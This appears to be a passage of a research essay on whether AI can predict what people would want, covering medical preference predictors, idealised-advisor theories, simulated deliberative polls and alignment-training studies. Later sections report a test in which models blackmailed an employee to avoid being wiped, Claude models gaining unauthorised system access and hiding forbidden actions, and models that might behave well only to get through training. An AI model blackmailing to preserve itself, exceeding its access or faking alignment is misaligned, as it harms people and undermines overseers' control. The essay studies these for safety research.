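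Earp and colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype by April 2026, so the evidence comes from simpler systems. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used conventional machine learning, not a language model, on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. They predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Their programs were correct in up to 70.6% of cases and more accurate than the people's own partners, even when they used only demographic facts.

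In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the choices of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Given only five, it was 53% accurate.

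Cheng and colleagues call this comparable to surrogates, but they tested no surrogates, and the relatives in earlier studies had answered different questions. A bigger problem, raised in the follow-up paper *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, is that such results came from data on patients who wanted much the same things. GPT-4 could do well on such patients by learning what the average one wants, but a personal predictor is meant to do better than predicting the average.

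Earp and colleagues are more hopeful because of a study that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, a result often called 85% accuracy. Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor with about 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. But if people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that does 85% as well is right 68% of the time, the same as the surrogates. The tests of "digital twins" were also discouraging, since detailed information about a person gave no significant gain over demographic facts.

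### Other people's statistics, changed minds and who decides

The objection about groups still partly applies to a personal predictor, because a language model has read far more text by other people than by the patient. Starke and Jox, who are critics of the idea, warn that the model could fall back on the most common view in its general training text when the patient held the opposite one. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control how strongly the personal text counts. That may be so, but average accuracy would be a poor way to check. The main concern is patients like the five who refused the clot-dissolving drug, and a model can be wrong about all five and still score 97.5%.

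Group statistics can also mislead. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A predictor trained on such records could treat distrust of hospitals as a wish to be resuscitated.

People also change their minds. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that most patients' preferences about the end of life are stable, but that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. The paper replies that this limits relatives' predictions as much as a machine's. That is a fair defence of the predictor, but it doesn't settle which preference should count. John wrote his email when he was healthy, and people who become disabled sometimes find the life more bearable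 than they had expected.

Predictors also raise the question of who has the right to decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea, though a major theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had decided by the patient's best interests. They rejected the moral claim behind substituted judgment, that a surrogate should choose as the patient would have, so they had no use for a prediction of that choice. Other critics fear that families will find it hard to resist a precise answer from a machine. Earp and colleagues want the predictor to be optional and people to stay responsible for the decision, but only a trial could show whether an exhausted wife would feel free to overrule a screen showing "87%".

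The hardest objection concerns whether the predictor should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the choice that best fits his values. Earp and colleagues prefer his values. They don't think doctors should withhold an intravenous drug from a patient just because he always refused injections out of a morbid fear of needles. This is sensible, but it undermines the tests, which score a predictor against what people say they would choose. A predictor that correctly set aside the fear of needles would score lower.

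### What someone would want if they knew more

Some philosophers think that correcting people's wants in this way tells us what is good for them. In 1986, Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows everything about the first one's body and circumstances and reasons without error. The second Lonnie would want the first to want clear fluids, and on Railton's theory this makes clear fluids good for him.

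The adviser says what he wants for the ordinary Lonnie, not for himself. This matters because a man who knows everything has no reason to see a doctor or buy a map. The theory is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about their own good without judging that good by somebody else's values.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that there may be no single adviser of this kind. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser has to know what each is like to live, but some lives depend on not knowing about others. Someone who remembers twenty years in a big city can't also know what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never considered leaving. Even if the adviser lived each life in turn, forgot it, and recovered all the memories at the end, they might not judge the lives well.

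A defender can reply that most choices require much less knowledge. Lonnie's adviser needs only a few facts about dehydration, and knowing one doesn't interfere with understanding another. This reply works for choosing a drink and probably for choosing some medical treatments, but it is much weaker for choosing what sort of person to become.

The order in which someone learns things may also matter. Suppose a young woman spends a year in a convent and then a year in an army, or does the two in reverse. The first year could change what she admires, and so how she judges the second. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) says that people form preferences in new situations through reflection, so those preferences aren't simply there to be extracted. If that is right, the same person could reach different conclusions by different routes, and nothing would make one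 of them the real answer.

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to all of humanity. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. To give Fred what he wants, you hand him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should likewise act on what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He called this our coherent extrapolated volition. The AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is what "coherent" refers to, and hold back where they conflict or can't be predicted.

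This partly answers the worry about routes, since the AI would ignore conclusions that depended on the route taken, but few conclusions might remain. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) questions whether humanity has a hidden common goal and argues that people have the moralities of their own cultures. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that the AI would have to solve the extrapolation problem before it could determine what counted as correct. The AI might also conclude that an idealised humanity would approve of some kindly deception, and so deceive us. The paper proposes starting instead with requirements such as accuracy and honesty, which it says almost any goal needs and people can check now.

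No experiment could score a model's answer to Railton's or Yudkowsky's question, because nobody has ever known everything relevant to their own life, and so there is no fully informed adviser to ask. We can inform a real person a little further, but only in one way, because we can't then return them to where they started and try another. Philosophers also disagree about which changes in someone's thinking count as improvements. That is a question of value, so data about what people conclude wouldn't settle it. Railton's and Yudkowsky's questions may have no good answer, like Nolan's question about who would have been president in 1990 had Lincoln lived.

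### Testing the first few steps

Researchers can still test a tiny part of Yudkowsky's question, which is whether a model predicts how people's views change after they learn or discuss something. The closest real event is a deliberative poll, in which a representative group answers questions, studies balanced material, discusses it and answers again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), these polls aim to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply.

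In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) simulated voters from America in One Room, a 2019 event for 526 American voters. They gave five models the voters' demographic profiles and asked the event's questions with and without balanced briefings. Five of the questions were about political opponents, for example whether "those people" are thinking clearly. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real voters' hostility fell by 0.21. Among the simulated voters, hostility rose by 0.50 with GPT-5.1, hardly changed with DeepSeek V3, and fell by between 1.04 and 1.42 with the other three models.

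The size of these changes is hard to trust. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility still fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reading about such topics doesn't make people less hostile to the other party, so more than half of Gemini's original drop of 1.36 may have had nothing to do with the briefings' arguments. When the questions named the party instead of saying "those people", Gemini's hostility fell by 0.34, close to the human figure.

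GPT-5.1's rise in hostility is more robust, since it remained at 0.24 when the questions named the party. But the real voters also met their opponents in moderated discussions, while the models mostly read. We don't know how voters who only read the briefings would have changed, and the meetings, rather than the reading, may have made people friendlier.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) simulated both the opinions and the discussion in a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who took a side, 57% initially favoured finishing them. This rose to 59.3% after presentations and reading, and was 59.2% after a three-day session. The researchers used six models to simulate 498 real survey respondents, each described by age, sex, province, occupation and party. Initial support for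 finishing the reactors ranged from 29% to 89% across models, but after three rounds of debate, a majority favoured stopping construction in every model's simulation. When asked directly what the real panel had recommended, all six gave the correct answer, which was to finish the reactors.

When the simulated people wrote without seeing one another's responses, support ended within nine points of where it had ended when they debated, even though the debates looked convincing, with participants answering one another and giving reasons on both sides. Most of the models were cheaper ones, all had their reasoning switched off, and each simulated person was described by only five facts. Even so, a forecast that the session would change nothing would have been more accurate than all six models.

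A steady average can hide many changes in individual answers, and those changes are what matter when judging what one person would want. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants in three other deliberative polls changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together. We can't tell whether the same thing happened in Korea, because the committee never released individual answers from the later surveys.

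Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested models on individual changes of mind using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They took 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply separately. The models were right between 54% and 59% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did best. Guessing would score 50%.

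Chen and colleagues report no human score on the same task, which may be very hard, since a poster might never have read the reply that "failed". But people were more likely to change their minds after replies that introduced new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. This difference matters because predicting what someone would think if they knew more depends heavily on judging how new material would affect them.

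### Long records of changed minds

A memoir can cover forty years of one person's thinking, while a poll lasts a few days. A woman might describe leaving her parents' church at twenty, the arguments she ignored at the time, and why one of them brought her back after her children were born. Novels and collected letters contain many such histories, which are far longer and more detailed than any experiment. If models can learn anything about slow reflection, they probably learn it from these texts.

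However, the record over-represents people who changed their minds. A jury drama in which the lone dissenter fails to sway the other eleven, and they convict, would make a dull film, and someone who reconsidered their faith and kept it has less reason to write a book. A model trained on such stories might expect discussion to change people's minds more than it does. That would fit the Korean results, although Jang and colleagues didn't trace them to training text. Memoirists, like historians, are also prone to hindsight bias.

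A woman's memoir, even if perfectly honest, describes only one sequence of experiences. A model can learn from it what she concluded after her marriage, her illness and the books she happened to read, but not what she would have concluded if they had come in a different order, which she doesn't know either.

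## Whether understanding people changes how a model acts

A good con man can tell which widow is lonely enough to lend him money and how bitterly she will regret it, but he takes the money anyway. Similarly, a language model could be able to say what people value and what they would regret without this much affecting what it does.

In a test by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a model working for an organisation learns from emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the kind of reasoning that models often wrote before they blackmailed him. The model acknowledged that using the affair could count as blackmail, called this an ethical grey area, and went ahead because being wiped would stop it from pursuing its goal.

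The model's plan relied on a sensible prediction that Kyle would call off the wipe if he feared exposure. Better judgment about people could therefore make a model more dangerous, unless something else makes it use that judgment well.

### The exchange between Barnett and Yudkowsky

For years, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrated the dangers of AI with wishes that go wrong. In one example, you want to get your mother out of a burning building, so you ask a genie to move her farther from the building's center, and it throws her out. You also wanted her alive and unhurt, and more besides than you could ever list.

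By 2023, GPT-4 could easily tell you that you would want your mother alive. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this ability should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Barnett agreed that they had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that understanding these values is different from caring about them. But Barnett thought they had also expected it to be difficult to build something we can consult that reliably tells good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that merely understands our values might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 answered ethical questions openly and, in Barnett's view, almost as well as an ordinary person.

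Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting something as complicated as human values into an AI's goals. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful if anyone could build the machine but don't give a reason to think anyone can. Bensinger, also of MIRI, wrote that he didn't think the institute had ever considered Barnett's third thing an important part of the problem.

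Barnett has a fairly good case about the history. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. That is a problem with specifying the goal rather than with getting the broom to care about it. But as Barnett says, whether the arguments are correct today matters much more than the history.

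One objection was that a programmer could also tell an AI to phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this would make a powerful AI safe. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger would be slow and would know hardly anything about the decision. A language model's knowledge of people is already part of the system making the decision, though that knowledge did not stop one model from blackmailing Kyle.

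The main disagreement is about what training can correct. Pretraining tends to correct a model's false beliefs about people because they make it predict text badly, but bad aims need not have that effect. Optimists reply that developers choose what to reward in later training, so they can penalise cruelty as directly as mistakes. Pessimists answer that a model that behaves well only to get through training would earn the same rewards as one that cares about people, so developers can't use the rewards to distinguish them.

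### What would change their minds

Barnett offered to bet that AI systems would soon be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people can. Losing that bet would have undermined the argument. The evidence so far mostly favours Barnett, at least for short stories about cause and permissibility, where models agreed with the majority almost as often as a typical person did. The models did much worse at assigning blame after a team had failed.

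A year later, Barnett restated the argument in terms of conduct, claiming that language models usually do what people mean instead of following their words to a literal extreme. Such behavior is stronger evidence than good answers to ethical questions, because it shows how models act. The claim would be wrong if capable models often followed instructions too literally, like Mickey's broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps fetching water until the room floods.

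Yudkowsky expected models to give good answers to ethical questions, so such answers wouldn't persuade him. His argument implies that he would need evidence about what a model wants. The best evidence would be good conduct in situations very unlike its training, where behaving badly would get the model what it wanted and nobody could stop it. Such evidence is hard to collect safely, because a responsible tester can only imitate situations in which an AI really could succeed in going rogue. Carlsmith (2025) calls these situations "dangerous inputs" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*.

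People who agree that current models behave well can still disagree about future ones. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in the 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models were "pretty well aligned". Yudkowsky and Soares argue in a recent book that training gives AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce rewarded behaviour, and that these drives could lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith takes this concern seriously in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, but is less worried than they are. Researchers can already test a small part of this concern by checking whether good conduct learned in one kind of situation carries over to another.

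### Training Claude on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues did this with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or the pretrained models they came from. Both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data can't have included it. The main tests gave a model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

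The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI faces a similar temptation, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted. They then tried examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons for resisting. Finally, they tried conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
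|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI does the right thing every time in the first two sets of examples, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from how it responds. An AI can avoid blackmail by getting on with its other work, as some in the first set did. Such examples show a model what to do but give little indication of why, and a model trained on them may not recognise a temptation that looks different.

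It is more surprising that the advice examples helped, because the AI in them isn't tempted at all. Their effect depended largely on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out this step, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than with no extra training.

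The researchers also ran an automated audit for misbehaviour in other situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on temptations like those in the tests improved the test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour on the audit. Anthropic had used such examples to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on cases like those in the tests can therefore hide misbehaviour that remains in other situations.

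### Stories about good machines

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on narrative text as well as on conversations about dilemmas. They suspected that Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a drama and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. So they generated stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, none of them written to match the tests. Training a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of these stories, before brief general training in conversation, significantly reduced its misbehaviour.

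A larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers also found that about 12,000 stories, many about ordinary difficult conversations, cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 when added to the documents. These stories narrated the character's thoughts and feelings as it set boundaries, coped with self-criticism or stayed calm. The researchers don't know whether this narration mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

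In a separate experiment with a model of Haiku's size, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later training with rewards. This matters because a developer would always do such training, and it could have erased the effect.

These results are fairly good evidence that stories can change how a model acts, which is a different effect from novels helping it predict words such as "him" and "would". They are weaker evidence about stories people have written, because a model generated these stories to teach particular behaviour.

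### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of existing text more directly by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most documents about AI removed, including those about villains such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% generated documents, which described AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

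The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked which of two actions it would take as an AI assistant. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can secretly make that successor loyal to its own values. The researchers had generated documents about situations like those in the first group of questions below, but none for the second group.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
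|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI evidently made the models choose worse. This supports the suspicion about science fiction, though the researchers removed technical writing and news along with the fiction. Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly on 34% of the first group of questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

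The bad examples had a less consistent effect. They made no difference on the second group of questions, and after post-training, the model trained on them made better choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

The fall from 40% to 6% is encouraging because the documents weren't written for those questions. But both groups of questions came from writing about AI safety, and the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote them all in the same two-choice format. Picking the better of two described actions is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so they can't say how much the scores would vary by chance, although a difference as large as 45% versus 9% is unlikely to be luck.

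The researchers tried adding classic novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both kinds of fiction did much worse than the documents about high-stakes situations, which were mostly dense descriptions of what an AI did and why. Most of a novel is about other characters, scenery and plot.

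This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, but Anthropic's stories were written to show an AI's reasons for its actions, while Huck's companion was often a minor character. Model size may matter too. Tice and colleagues suspect that their small models couldn't apply a lesson from a peaceful river journey to a decision about deceiving their developers, and Claude may be better at this.

### How far the training carries

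The Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions unwanted behaviour outside the tests, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

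Lindsey's view is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the most obvious kind of training carried over badly and some other kinds carried over better. They warn that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AIs barely changed the models' scores on a general personality test. The documents also didn't prevent a known problem in which training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it behave badly in general.

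This is mixed evidence in the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky. Training on advice to people changed what Claude did when it was tempted itself, which counts against the view that good conduct can't spread beyond the examples in training. But the spread is uneven, and nobody can yet reliably predict where it will stop, as a pessimist would expect.

### Judging consequences or playing a part

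Stories about good AIs could improve a model's conduct in two ways. The model might get better at judging what its actions would do to people, and act on that judgment. Or it might learn that AIs like Claude don't blackmail people, and take on that character. The second possibility resembles Anthropic's persona selection model, a theory meant to help explain why AI assistants behave as if they were human.

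Several results suggest that the character a model plays strongly affects how it acts. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although sabotage would have done the same harm. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". If the training had mainly taught the models about consequences, the name should have made little difference.

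In the example that Kutasov and colleagues print, the benefit of giving reasons looks more like a change in character than an improvement in prediction. The model trained on advice makes no prediction about Kyle that the blackmailing model had missed. Its reasoning includes the risk that exposure could destroy his marriage, but it refuses mainly because the organisation made the decision properly and an AI that blackmails people can't be trusted. If anything, it gives less weight to the consequences for its goal. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

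Neither study measured whether the training improved the models' predictions about people, so neither can settle the question. A better experiment would change the character and the consequences separately. Researchers could take one pretrained model and train three copies on equal amounts of text:

- The first copy reads stories in which an AI with an invented name behaves well, but every story stops at the decision, before anything comes of it.
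- The second reads stories with no AI in them, which follow what people's good and bad decisions did to others.
- The third reads about something irrelevant, such as gardening.

The researchers would then have each copy forecast the results of new experiments on people and take the temptation tests under several names. If the first copy behaved better only under the invented name and forecast no better than the third, it would be playing a character. If the second copy forecast better and also behaved better under every name, its behavior would more likely come from better judgment. The second copy might instead forecast better but also become more skilful at blackmailing Kyle.

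Tice and colleagues have tried something close to the first part. When they told their model that it was the virtuous being from the stories, it made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. But they had also removed most text about AI from its training, which by itself reduces bad choices, so the stories may not have caused the improvement. They suggest a fairer comparison, in which the stories about the invented being would come from the same source as the documents about AI assistants.

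A model can't play a wise character well without some judgment about consequences, so a further test is needed to tell whether it acts on those consequences or only plays a role. Suppose an AI that sorts a clinic's post opens a private letter by mistake. In one version the letter contains only an embarrassing secret, and in another it mentions an allergy that makes a patient's new prescription dangerous. A model that has only learned to play a discreet assistant will keep quiet both times, while one that acts on the consequences will warn the doctor about the allergy.

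If the model doesn't mention the allergy, the researchers can ask it separately what will happen to the patient. It lacks judgment if it doesn't know, but a correct answer shows that it has the knowledge and didn't use it, like a player who predicts "rock" but doesn't play "paper". The researchers could then repeat the test with the danger stated in the instructions. If the model now warns the doctor, it had probably failed to notice that the allergy mattered. If it still doesn't, more knowledge of people is unlikely to help, and Yudkowsky's worry about the model's goals becomes the more plausible explanation.
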